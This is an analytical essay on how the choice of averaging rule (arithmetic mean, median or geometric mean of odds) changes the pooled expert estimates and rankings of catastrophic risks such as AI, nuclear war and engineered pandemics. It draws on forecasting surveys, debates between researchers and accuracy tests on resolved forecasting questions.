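The database can itself produce a rank reversal. Three of its sources cover both nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Ord gives 0.1% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics, and the Oxford poll gives 1% and 2%. A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gives 0.005% and 0.0001%, counting "synthetic biology" as the engineered risk. Aird also lists an estimate by James Fodor, a critic of Ord's numbers, who put engineered pandemics at 0.0002% but has no nuclear entry. Pooling these gives:

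| Rule | Nuclear war (three sources) | Engineered pandemic (same three) | Engineered pandemic with Fodor added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.37% | 1.7% | 1.25% |
| Median | 0.1% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.080% | 0.086% | 0.019% |

With the three shared sources, pandemics lead by a factor of 20 under the median and by almost nothing under the geometric mean of odds. Adding Fodor's estimate puts nuclear war first under the geometric mean of odds, at four times the pandemic figure, while pandemics stay well ahead under the mean and the median. Fodor wrote that the estimates "should not be taken very seriously". The order reverses because Fodor, a sceptic, gave a number for pandemics but not for nuclear war, which can happen in any collection of separate estimates.

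The median in the last column also depends heavily on how the two middle answers, 2% and 0.0002%, are averaged. Averaging their log-odds instead of the percentages gives 0.02%, which would put nuclear war first under the median too.

The choice of average doesn't matter much when the estimates are close together. Luisa Rodriguez collected four estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear war: 1.40%, 2.21%, 0.39% and 0.40%. Their arithmetic mean is 1.10%, their median 0.90% and their geometric mean of odds 0.84%. The highest result is only 1.3 times the lowest, because the four estimates differ by less than a factor of six. Most of them also already summarized evidence or a group's opinions, so any extreme answers behind them were gone before Rodriguez averaged them.

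### Panels that cover several risks

The obvious remedy is to ask one group about every risk and publish all the answers. Samotsvety (2024) nearly did this in October 2024, when seven of its forecasters estimated the chance that various catastrophes would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. The group published the individual answers and ranked most of the risks by the geometric mean of odds.

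The lists for war and for a third world war each seem to lack one answer. The ranges in the group's summary table go down to 18% and 5%, which appear in neither list, and adding them reproduces the published totals. With those two answers included, the rules give:

| Risk | Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War of any kind | 6 | 24.1% | 20.8% | 23.5% |
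| Natural pandemic | 6 | 23.1% | 24.5% | 22.2% |
| AI | 6 | 17.3% | 13% | 9.7% |
| Third world war | 5 | 15.4% | 10% | 12.5% |

War ranks above a natural pandemic under the mean and the geometric mean of odds, but below it under the median. One forecaster gave 40% for war, which raises both of war's averages, and one gave only 10% for a pandemic, which lowers both of the pandemic's. The median doesn't depend on how extreme these two estimates are.

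AI's rank also depends on the average used. It is below a third world war in Samotsvety's published ranking, but would be above it under the mean or the median. Two low answers, 1% and 2%, pull down AI's geometric mean of odds. Without the unlisted 5%, the mean for a third world war rises to 18%, and AI ranks below it under the mean as well.

These reversals are real, since the estimates share a threshold and a date, but they are small. A single different answer could undo several of them, and not everyone answered every question. Biological weapons stay far behind, at about 2% under every rule. The ranking has no separate entry for nuclear war. Its categories also overlap, so an AI-invented weapon used in a world war would count three times.

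Some biological forecasts are published with their spread, but separately from forecasts of the other risks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how likely a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, with a quarter of the answers at 0.005% or below and a quarter at 1% or above. The median is about 60 times the lower quartile, while the upper quartile is only about three times the median. This skew would probably pull a geometric mean of odds well below 0.3%, so a list that used this rule for biology and a median for nuclear war would understate biological risk.

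The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a larger panel, surveyed in May and June 2026. Its members estimated both the chance that AI would directly cause the death of more than 10% of humanity and the chance of that many deaths from any cause. The experts' median for AI by 2100 was 10% if AI progress is rapid up to 2030 and 2% if it is slow. Their median for all causes was 15% in the rapid case. The AI figure is therefore five times higher in the rapid case than in the slow one, a bigger change than the choice between mean and median made in the 2023 survey.

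The institute also divided each person's AI estimate by that person's estimate for all causes and took the median of these shares, which avoids comparing medians that come from different people. In the rapid case the median share was 67%, so at least half of the experts attribute two-thirds or more of the total risk to AI. For them AI must rank above nuclear war and pandemics that AI doesn't cause, since those together make up no more than a third. In the slow case the median share was about 30%, and AI's rank would depend on how the other 70% divides between nuclear war, pandemics and everything else.

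## What the disagreement is taken to mean

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. The best single forecast depends on why they differ. They may have seen different evidence, or one may be right about how the world works and the other wrong, or one may have given a number without much thought. Most people who defend a pooling rule assume one of these explanations, though they don't always say which.

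### If the experts have seen different evidence

When experts hold separate pieces of evidence, a combined estimate should add their evidence together. Alex Mennen, who prefers to average probabilities, admits an exception for this case in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Two experts start at 50% on some claim, investigate independently and both end at 25%. Each has found evidence three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Together, their evidence favors the claim being false by nine to one, which puts its probability at 10%, below either expert's figure. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%.

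The same reasoning applied to 10% and 0.1% gives answers a hundredfold apart, depending on where the two experts began:

| Both started at | First expert's evidence | Second expert's evidence | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | Divides the odds by 111 | 0.1% |
| 1% | Multiplies the odds by 11 | Divides the odds by 10 | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | Multiplies the odds by 111 | None | 10% |

Averaging the log-odds gives 1.04%, which would be exactly right if both experts had started at 1.04%. Past impacts supply a starting point for asteroids, but people disagree about the starting point for AI. One person may begin from how rarely species like ours die out, and another from what tends to happen when a more capable species arrives.

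Real forecasters share only some of their evidence. Some analysts allow for this by extremizing, which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, would consider extremizing for groups whose past pooled forecasts were underconfident. Extremizing moves an estimate away from 50%, so it always lowers the estimate for a rare catastrophe. For example, a power of 1.5 turns 1% into 0.1%.

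Using the same power for every risk does not change the ranking. But an analyst might decide that AI forecasters have more separate evidence than nuclear forecasters do, and extremize only the AI estimate. An AI estimate of 1% would then fall below a nuclear war estimate of 0.5%.

### Pooling before or after the news

A more formal argument for averaging log-odds concerns evidence that everyone shares. In 1964 the statistician Albert Madansky wrote about "externally Bayesian" groups, which, seen from outside, change their estimates as one person following Bayes' rule would.

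Suppose our two experts see news that they agree is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. An analyst can pool their old estimates and then update the result, or have each expert update first and then pool the new estimates. Updating first moves one expert from 10% to 52.6% and the other from 0.1% to 0.99%.

| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, then update | 9.5% | 34.7% |
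| Update, then pool | 9.5% | 26.8% |

Multiplying everyone's odds by ten multiplies their geometric mean by ten, so the order makes no difference. With the arithmetic mean it does. Christian Genest proved in 1984 that, under some technical conditions, only the logarithmic pool and its weighted versions have this property. (On a single yes-or-no question, the median of an odd-sized group has it too, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same number leaves the same person in the middle.)

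The tournament's forecasts date from 2022, so someone might want to adjust the pooled AI figure for what has happened since. With an externally Bayesian rule, this gives the same result as having each forecaster update and then pooling the forecasts again, provided the forecasters agree on how strong the new evidence is.

Mennen considers the property undesirable in any rule that always gives experts equal weight. News about a catastrophe is also evidence about the experts, because some of them will have expected that news more than others. Suppose the news had a 50% chance of appearing if the catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. The expert who put the catastrophe at 10% gave the news a 9.5% chance of appearing, and the expert who put it at 0.1% gave the news a 5.0% chance. The first expert gave the news nearly twice the probability, so someone who began with equal weights should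 now give that expert 65% of the weight.

With those weights, the arithmetic mean of the updated estimates is 34.7%, the same as from pooling first. The geometric mean of odds is 17.8%, which no longer matches the 9.5% from pooling first. So the arithmetic mean passes the test if the weights are updated on the evidence, and the geometric mean of odds passes if they stay fixed.

I think Mennen has the better of this argument in principle, but it helps only when something happens that the experts predicted differently.

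The same expert may also have predicted well on nuclear questions and badly on AI, so even a single rule for reweighting experts will produce different weights for different risks.

### Whether a tiny number means strong evidence

Sevilla objects to the arithmetic mean mainly because it barely reflects how low a low estimate is. If an outsider puts an event at 10% and an insider with privileged information puts it at 1 in 1,000, the arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it is still about 5% if the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead. The same change lowers the geometric mean of odds from 1.04% to 0.33%. Sevilla thinks a pooled estimate should respond like this to the strength of the insider's evidence.

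Mennen objects that the insider in the story knows more, which would justify unequal weights under any rule. Sevilla replies that the story works just as well with two equally knowledgeable experts.

Mennen also denies that extreme probabilities need strong evidence. Two experts predict the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert claims to know something remarkable about the coin, although 10% looks like the more moderate number. For that sequence, the arithmetic mean of the two estimates is 5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 0.03%.

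Someone who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at one in a million may have a detailed reason to think AI is safe, or may simply assume that unprecedented disasters are very unlikely. In the second case, the low number is only the sceptic's starting assumption, and the person who says 10% is the one claiming to have evidence.

A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* tested the question with a simulation. The probability of an event started at 50% and drifted as evidence came in, and each expert saw it at a random time without knowing how late. Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and by more when the probability moved around more. The experts' evidence overlapped almost completely, so shared evidence alone doesn't refute Sevilla's rule. But the 50% starting point matters, because it means that an estimate near zero probably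 comes from an expert who saw more evidence. If the probability had started at one in a million, the tiny estimates might have come from the experts who had seen the least.

This makes it hard to defend interpreting low estimates the same way for every risk on a list. A very low estimate for natural extinction can rest on the long survival of our genus, but no such record supports an equally low estimate for AI.

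### If exactly one forecaster is right

Now suppose one of the two experts has the right model of the world, the other's estimate adds nothing, and nobody can tell which is which. The law of total probability then gives the answer:

P(catastrophe) = P(first is right) × 10% + P(second is right) × 0.1%.

If the forecasters are equally likely to be right, the combined probability is the arithmetic mean of their estimates, 5.05%. With n forecasters, each estimate has a weight of 1/n. Under these assumptions any other result is a mistake, however far apart the estimates are.

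This seems to suit AI better than most risks, since the camps hold competing views of what AI is. Sevilla accepts the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and uses the geometric mean of odds for people's all-things-considered views. The two can be hard to tell apart. A forecaster who gives 0.1% may think AI is almost certainly harmless but allow a 1% chance that the 10% camp is right. Averaging that forecast with 10% then counts the 10% camp's view twice.

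The model also assumes that nobody can tell from the estimates alone who is right. One reader of Mennen's essay imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain. Someone replied with the same ten estimates for a different question, whether within a year you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people work out how rare such a sequence should be. The tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, so the high estimate, which was absurd for the lottery, is the only informed one here.

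Even when one forecaster is right, the arithmetic mean of the estimates can be the wrong figure for the question being asked. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of an institution whose yearly chance of failing is either 10% or 0.1%, with each equally likely. It will last 10 years on average if the first estimate is right and 1,000 if the second is, so its expected lifespan is 505 years. A constant yearly risk of 5.05%, the arithmetic mean of the two estimates, would imply only about 20 years.

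The pooled yearly risk falls over time because each year of survival is evidence for the lower estimate. After 20 years, the chance that the 10% estimate is right has dropped from 50% to 11%, and the pooled yearly risk is 1.2%. A mean of yearly extinction risks, like the one from the tournament's public data, is therefore a forecast for the first year and overstates the risk in later years.

### Risks that have parts

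Mennen's other main argument is that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events that cover every outcome must add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging the log-odds separately gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The arithmetic mean gives each event one third, for a total of 100%.

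A rule respects marginalization if pooling the parts and adding them gives the same result as pooling the total. The arithmetic mean always does. In Mennen's example the geometric mean of odds misses by only 2.5 points, but the error can be much larger for rare risks. Suppose two experts agree about biological risk as a whole but disagree about its source:

| Cause of the next catastrophe | Natural pathogen | Engineered pathogen | Either |
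|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| Second expert | 0.01% | 1% | 1.01% |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.505% | 0.505% | 1.01% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1.01% |

Under the geometric mean of odds, the two parts add up to 0.2%, a fifth of the total. If the pooled estimate for AI were 0.5%, biological risk would rank above AI when respondents gave a single estimate for it, and below AI when they estimated each source separately and the results were added.

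One remedy is to rescale the pooled numbers so that they add up to 100%. Mennen replies that the estimate for one event then depends on which other events the survey covers. In the three-event example, the estimate for the first event rises from 32.5% to 33.3% when the survey also covers the other two, although no expert has changed their mind.

Others reject the requirement. The statistician Dennis Lindley called marginalization a flawed test in 1983. Sevilla at first counted the three-event example against averaging log-odds, but withdrew the concession after deciding that merging outcomes isn't a natural operation in Bayesian reasoning. Even if he is right, people who rank risks routinely merge outcomes. They often split biological risk into natural and engineered pathogens but keep AI as a single category, so the same rule can affect the two risks differently.

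### What the stakes require

Ord's best-known objection to the geometric mean of odds concerns decisions. In the example, one option is worth 10 for certain, and another is worth 500 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Two experts put p at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble's expected value is 25.25 under the arithmetic mean of their estimates and about 5 under the geometric mean of odds, so only the arithmetic mean favours taking it.

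If the second expert instead says one in a billion, the arithmetic mean hardly changes. The geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.001%, so low that the gamble would not be worth taking even if the prize were a thousand times larger. Ord finds this crazy, since one of the two experts still gives a 10% chance of winning.

Another way to state the objection is to ask how much weight the first expert's estimate would need for a weighted arithmetic mean to equal the geometric one. If the first expert says 10%, that weight is about 1 in 10 when the second says 0.1%, but about 1 in 9,500 when the second says one in a billion. The second expert can therefore make the first look almost certainly wrong just by giving a smaller number.

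Sevilla answered that the best forecast is the probability of the event given everyone's estimates, which can't depend on how anyone plans to use it. If that probability really is 1%, the gamble is worth 5 and refusing is correct. Another participant argued that a calibrated expert would almost never say one in ten trillion while another said 50%, unless one of them had something close to direct knowledge of the outcome. Ord replied that scientists do give such numbers. They run a calculation, get one in a trillion, and report it without allowing for the chance that the calculation is wrong.

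The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness. In the discussion below *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), Sevilla pointed out that one dissenter among ten experts can keep the pooled estimate at a tenth of the dissenter's figure or more. When everyone's life is at stake, a tenth of almost any alarming number is enough to justify a great deal of spending. A risk could then rank high mainly because the panel included someone very worried about it.

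Expected deaths are proportional to probability whatever the cause, so anyone persuaded by Ord should use the arithmetic mean for every risk on the list. The estimates needn't be weighted equally, though. The long survival of our genus is a good reason to give almost no weight to the answer of about 50% given in the tournament for extinction from natural causes, but nobody has a comparable reason to dismiss the highest answers on AI.

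### If the extremes are careless

The median suits an analyst who distrusts the extreme answers at both ends and can't check them. Suppose nine people say 1%:

| Tenth person's answer | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 99% | 10.8% | 2.5% | 1% |

Careless low estimates have little effect on the arithmetic mean, but careless high ones can distort both it and the geometric mean of odds. Sevilla recommends the median when a group includes badly calibrated outliers that the analyst can't remove. He also mentions the option of winsorizing, or clipping estimates at set percentiles such as the 5th and 95th.

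A reader of Mennen's essay described a model in which all disagreement is error, with each forecaster perceiving the true log-odds plus random noise. In a large group the noise cancels out on the log-odds scale, so the median and the geometric mean of odds both approach the truth, but the arithmetic mean of the probabilities does not. If the truth is 1% and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 in natural log-odds, the arithmetic mean approaches about 9.4% as the group grows.

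Mennen pointed out that if there is only one such forecaster, who says 1%, the expected probability is higher than 1%, because the truth could be well above or below that figure and the high possibilities add more to the expected probability than the low ones take away. If all values of the log-odds were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is again about 9.4%. With nine forecasters whose average log-odds correspond to 1%, it is about 1.6%. So even when all disagreement is noise, the best forecast from a small panel is somewhat above the panel's median.

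If the same people fill in the same form about AI, nuclear war and pandemics, they are probably about as careless on each question, which supports using the median for all three risks. But the median would be a poor choice for a risk on which a well-informed minority disagrees with everyone else, and some AI specialists would say AI is such a risk.

### Choosing a rule for each risk

Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds by default, the arithmetic mean for mutually exclusive models, and the median when there are careless outliers. He presents these recommendations as best guesses, and warns against trying several corrections and keeping the result one likes.

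The warning matters for rankings because using a different mean for each risk can put either AI or nuclear war first. An analyst could argue that AI forecasters belong to rival camps, which calls for the arithmetic mean, while nuclear forecasters share the same history and climate models, which calls for the geometric mean of odds. AI's yearly extinction risk in the tournament would then be 128 times that of nuclear war. Another analyst could argue that the high AI answers come from a few enthusiasts, which calls for the geometric mean of odds, while nuclear forecasters rely on competing models of nuclear winter, which calls for the arithmetic mean. Nuclear war would then rank first, at nearly four times the AI figure.

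Under any single rule, AI led that comparison by a factor of six to ten. Mixing the rules can therefore reverse even the tournament's firmest result. Different kinds of disagreement may call for different rules, but an analyst who wants to mix them needs evidence about how the forecasters reached their answers.

### Forty-two people on AI

The survey in *Dissolving AI Risk* shows how much these assumptions can matter. In 2022 Alex Bates asked 42 readers of online forums how likely an out-of-control AI would be to cause a catastrophe if someone built AI of human level or beyond. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert.

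Bates used a six-step model adapted from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The steps are that people have strong incentives to build such systems, safe ones are harder to build than dangerous ones, nobody deliberately tells the AI to cause the disaster, the AI gets an opportunity to do great damage, it goes on to disempower humanity, and the result counts as an existential catastrophe. Respondents estimated the probability of each step, given the ones before it, and the probability of the whole sequence.

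To combine the answers, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord had used on the question of why we see no aliens. A computer generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one it picked a random respondent's answer to the first step, another random answer to the second, and so on, then multiplied the six. The headline 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds of these forecasts. Bates also published or later calculated other summaries of the same survey:

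| What was pooled | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial forecasts | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Each person's own six answers, multiplied | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Each step separately, with the six results then multiplied | 18.7% | – |
| Direct answers about the whole | 23.2% | – |

The first column varies more than tenfold, even though every row uses the same rule. A 99% answer can offset a 1% answer when we pool a single step, but when we multiply the steps, one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. For example, four steps at 60% and a fifth at 10% multiply to 1.3%. Some respondents also skipped questions, which may account for part of the difference between the rows.

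Mixing answers from different people also lowers the arithmetic mean. One of the essay's readers imagined a respondent who gives 10% at each of six steps and another who gives 99%. Multiplying each person's six answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If their answers are shuffled, each step averages 54.5%, and the mean total falls to 2.6%. Shuffling assumes that someone optimistic about one step is no more likely to be optimistic about the next. Bates found only limited correlation between the answers, but in the real survey the shuffled mean was still little more than half the unshuffled one.

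Bates cared more about the spread than about the 1.6%. About half the artificial forecasts were below 3%, so the essay concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world. One critic replied that this reading contradicts the 1.6% estimate. If there is a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk exceeds 35%, as the results implied, then those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, so the total cannot be 1.6%. Treating the forecasts as worlds we might live in is the "one forecaster is right" model, which requires the arithmetic mean.

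Bates answered with the example of a house. If a bad electrician did the wiring, the house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and otherwise 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring instead of preparing for an average risk. This is good advice and a reason to report the spread, but it doesn't justify the 1.6% figure, because an owner who can't find out still faces the arithmetic mean.

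Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gave the essay a third prize in 2023, and the argument resumed in the comments on Schukraft's announcement. Ted Sanders, another entrant in the contest, thought the comparison with aliens failed. He argued that the expected number of alien civilisations can be high even if there are probably none, because those are different quantities, whereas an average of probabilities for one event is itself a probability of that event. Zach Stein-Perlman called the geometric mean of odds irrelevant here and wanted 9.7% as the headline figure.

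Sanders also worried that a single answer of 0% would have reduced the whole result to zero, though Bates had changed answers of 0% to 1%. Sevilla thought an analyst can ignore anyone who answers zero, because they aren't taking the question seriously. Sevilla thought the real problem was treating the steps as independent, and proposed using the geometric mean of odds to pool each person's overall probability instead.

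That remedy has two versions. Multiplying each person's own steps gives 2.3%, and using their direct answers gives 23.2%, which is higher than the figure Stein-Perlman wanted. A ranking that put a multiplied estimate for AI beside a direct estimate for nuclear war could therefore move AI down several places before anyone chose a pooling rule. The lowest answers also have a large influence. When Bates removed the top and bottom tenth of answers at each step, the headline estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

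### Declining to pool

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not use any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that extinction from AI is too unlike anything in the past for inductive methods to estimate its odds. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. If they are right, averaging the estimates can't help, because the individual estimates contain too little information.

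They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of possible risks. One reader objected that someone who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that strict policies are unnecessary either.

Nuclear war has a milder version of the same problem. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* cites the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, who compares forecasting nuclear use to predicting a modern US presidential election from only the results before 1804. Acton still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, partly because it prompts useful conditional questions, such as how a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would change the odds. Someone who refuses to give a number for AI but accepts one for nuclear war has to explain why the two should be treated differently. They also can't rank all three risks without a number for AI.

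A less drastic option is to publish the range. Sevilla recommends giving the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and the number of forecasters alongside any pooled estimate. The spread is most useful when someone could still gather more information, because it indicates how far the estimate might move.

However, ranges often don't produce a ranking. In the tournament, the middle 90% of non-zero answers on yearly extinction risk ran from about 1 in 83 million to 1 in 170 for AI, and from about 1 in 11 million to 1 in 2,000 for nuclear war. The nuclear range lies entirely inside the AI range, so AI is the greater risk at the upper ends of the ranges and the smaller risk at the lower ends.

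A government that has to divide a budget will still treat one risk as larger, so it again has to choose how to average the estimates. Mennen begins with a person who will say only that a probability is between 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean of the two limits is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2%.

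## How the rules have performed where outcomes are known

Forecasters have answered hundreds of questions whose outcomes we now know, so we can compare how accurate their pooled answers are under each rule. The geometric mean of odds has usually been the most accurate, followed by the median and then the arithmetic mean. But the margins are small, and the largest comparison had no forecasts below 1%, while many estimates of extinction risk are far lower.

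### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (*Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) The logarithmic score, or log score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Lower is better for both, and a forecaster gets the best expected score on either by stating the probability they believe.

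The two scores treat a confident miss very differently:

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Log score if the event happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001% | 0.999998 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

If the event happens, a forecast of one in a million gets hardly a larger penalty under the Brier score than a forecast of 1%. Under the log score its penalty is three times that of the 1% forecast, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty.

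In the five-forecaster example, the pooled estimate for AI was 10.2% under the arithmetic mean and 0.37% under the geometric mean of odds. Over many similar questions, which estimate scored better would depend on how often the events happened. Under the Brier score, the arithmetic mean does better if they happen more than 5.3% of the time, which is halfway between the two estimates. Under the log score, it does better above about 3%, because that score heavily penalizes a 0.37% forecast when the event happens.

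Neyman and Roughgarden show that for every score of this kind, one pooling rule guarantees the largest improvement over picking an expert at random and repeating that expert's forecast. For the log score it is the geometric mean of odds, and for the Brier score it is the arithmetic mean. With experts at 10% and 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds improves the log score by 0.043 and the arithmetic mean improves the Brier score by 0.00245, whether or not the event happens. On real questions, the geometric mean of odds has beaten the arithmetic mean under both scores, even though the arithmetic mean has the better guarantee under the Brier score.

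### Geopolitics, trivia and Metaculus

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a method of combining forecasts on 69 geopolitical events, using forecasts from more than 1,300 people. The method takes the geometric mean of odds and extremizes it, meaning it pushes the result away from 50%. It beat several widely used rules. According to Sevilla, the geometric mean of odds also beat the arithmetic mean and the median on these questions without being extremized.

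In a 1978 experiment, David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 trivia questions, and the arithmetic mean performed about as well as the geometric mean of odds. The individual answers lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules rarely differ much.

The largest comparison uses questions from Metaculus. In 2021 a forum user called Simon M pooled the forecasts on 847 yes-or-no questions with known answers, half of which had at least 78 forecasters:

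| Rule | Brier score | Log score | Log score with recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.392 |

The log scores are easier to compare as probabilities. A forecaster who assigned a probability of 66.4% to the actual outcome every time would match the best rule's score of 0.409. The equivalent probability is 65.9% for the median and 64.5% for the arithmetic mean, so the best and worst rules are about two percentage points apart.

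Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy more than changing the averaging rule did. The arithmetic mean with these weights scored better (0.392) than the geometric mean of odds without them (0.409). This is a reason to worry at least as much about the age of the 2022 tournament's forecasts as about how to average them.

The geometric mean of odds may also have benefited from the kinds of questions on Metaculus. Many ask whether some interesting event will happen, and Simon M found that users tend to overestimate the chance that it will. This favors a rule that gives lower estimates for unlikely events. People who answer surveys about catastrophes may also overestimate the chance of dramatic events, but there are no outcomes to check this against.

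*Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* tests methods that weight forecasters by signs of good judgement, such as the quality of their reasoning and their willingness to change their minds. Across three sets of forecasts, most of the methods were about equally accurate, and most beat both the simple average and the median.

### Extremizing

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, helps explain why extremizing might work. It analyses four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments and finds that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by cancelling random errors. Simple averaging makes little use of evidence that only some forecasters have, which extremizing is meant to allow for.

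It is hard to choose the power to which the pooled odds should be raised. Jaime Sevilla, posting as Jsevillamol, reports that the best power for the 69 geopolitical questions was somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92. Simon M tried 2.5 on Metaculus questions, and the log score got worse, rising from 0.409 to 0.430. Sevilla then used 1.5 on a slightly larger set of 899 questions, and the score improved from 0.410 to 0.391. A power of 1.5 turns a pooled estimate of 10% into 3.6%, while a power of 2.5 turns it into 0.4%, which gives a very bad log score whenever the event happens.

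Even the successful result may not hold for later questions. By Metaculus's own measure, its users were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident afterwards. Simon M objected that unless forecasts are perfectly calibrated, raising the odds to some power will always improve them in hindsight. A fairer test is to choose the power that worked best on the last 100 questions and apply it to the next ones. Over about 200 questions, Simon M found no distinguishable improvement over the plain geometric mean of odds with this method.

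Underconfidence also casts doubt on the main comparison. Mennen pointed out that averaging log-odds already gives more extreme results than averaging probabilities, so it would win whenever forecasters are underconfident. We can check this with Sevilla's figures, which include both rules after extremizing each by roughly its best power:

| Rule | Log score | Log score after extremizing |
|---|---|---|
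| Geometric mean of odds | 0.410 | 0.391 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Difference | 0.029 | 0.008 |

Nearly three-quarters of the difference disappears, so I think Mennen was mostly right about why the geometric mean of odds did better, although a small advantage remains. For catastrophic risks, it matters whether respondents are underconfident in the same way, which would mean their estimates are typically too high, but nobody knows whether they are.

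Neyman and Roughgarden offer a way to choose the power without looking at the outcomes. It depends only on the number of forecasters, n:

power = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1).

This formula gives a power of 1.29 for two people and approaches √3 (about 1.73) for large groups. Neyman explains that it gives the best worst-case result across possible arrangements of evidence, provided that each additional forecaster adds less new information than the one before. It was derived for estimates of quantities, so Sevilla's use of it for log-odds is an extrapolation. Neyman thinks the power should ultimately come from data.

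Their method also requires a baseline, the estimate that forecasters would have shared before seeing their separate evidence. The extremized log-odds are

baseline + power × (average log-odds − baseline), with the baseline also in log-odds.

Ordinary extremizing uses a baseline of 50%. On Metaculus, about 36% of the questions had resolved "yes", and using that figure as the baseline gave the best score of any method Sevilla tried. He notes that this result is slightly misleading, since nobody knew the figure in advance.

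For rare events, the baseline can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose the pooled estimate for a catastrophe is 1% and the power is 1.73:

| Baseline | Extremized estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.035% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 5.2% |

The highest result is about 150 times the lowest. A baseline of 0.1% raises the estimate because the forecasters must have seen evidence of danger to reach 1%. There is no agreed baseline for AI, and using different baselines for AI and nuclear war could easily reverse their order.

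### The first results from the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the tournament's forecasters on only 38 questions, all of which had resolved by mid-2025. The questions cover subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. In a bell-shaped distribution, a forecaster one standard deviation above average beats 84% of the group. Public participants were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median tournament participant. The median's advantage over individual forecasts is good evidence for pooling, but the median was not compared with another pooling rule.

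Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, and it did not beat the trend formula. Assuming no change would also have produced a perfect score on human extinction every year so far, so we can learn little from a good record on questions where little happened.

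The biggest surprises were about AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on the MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on the MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on the QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results are far from independent, since all of them came from AI improving faster than people expected. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

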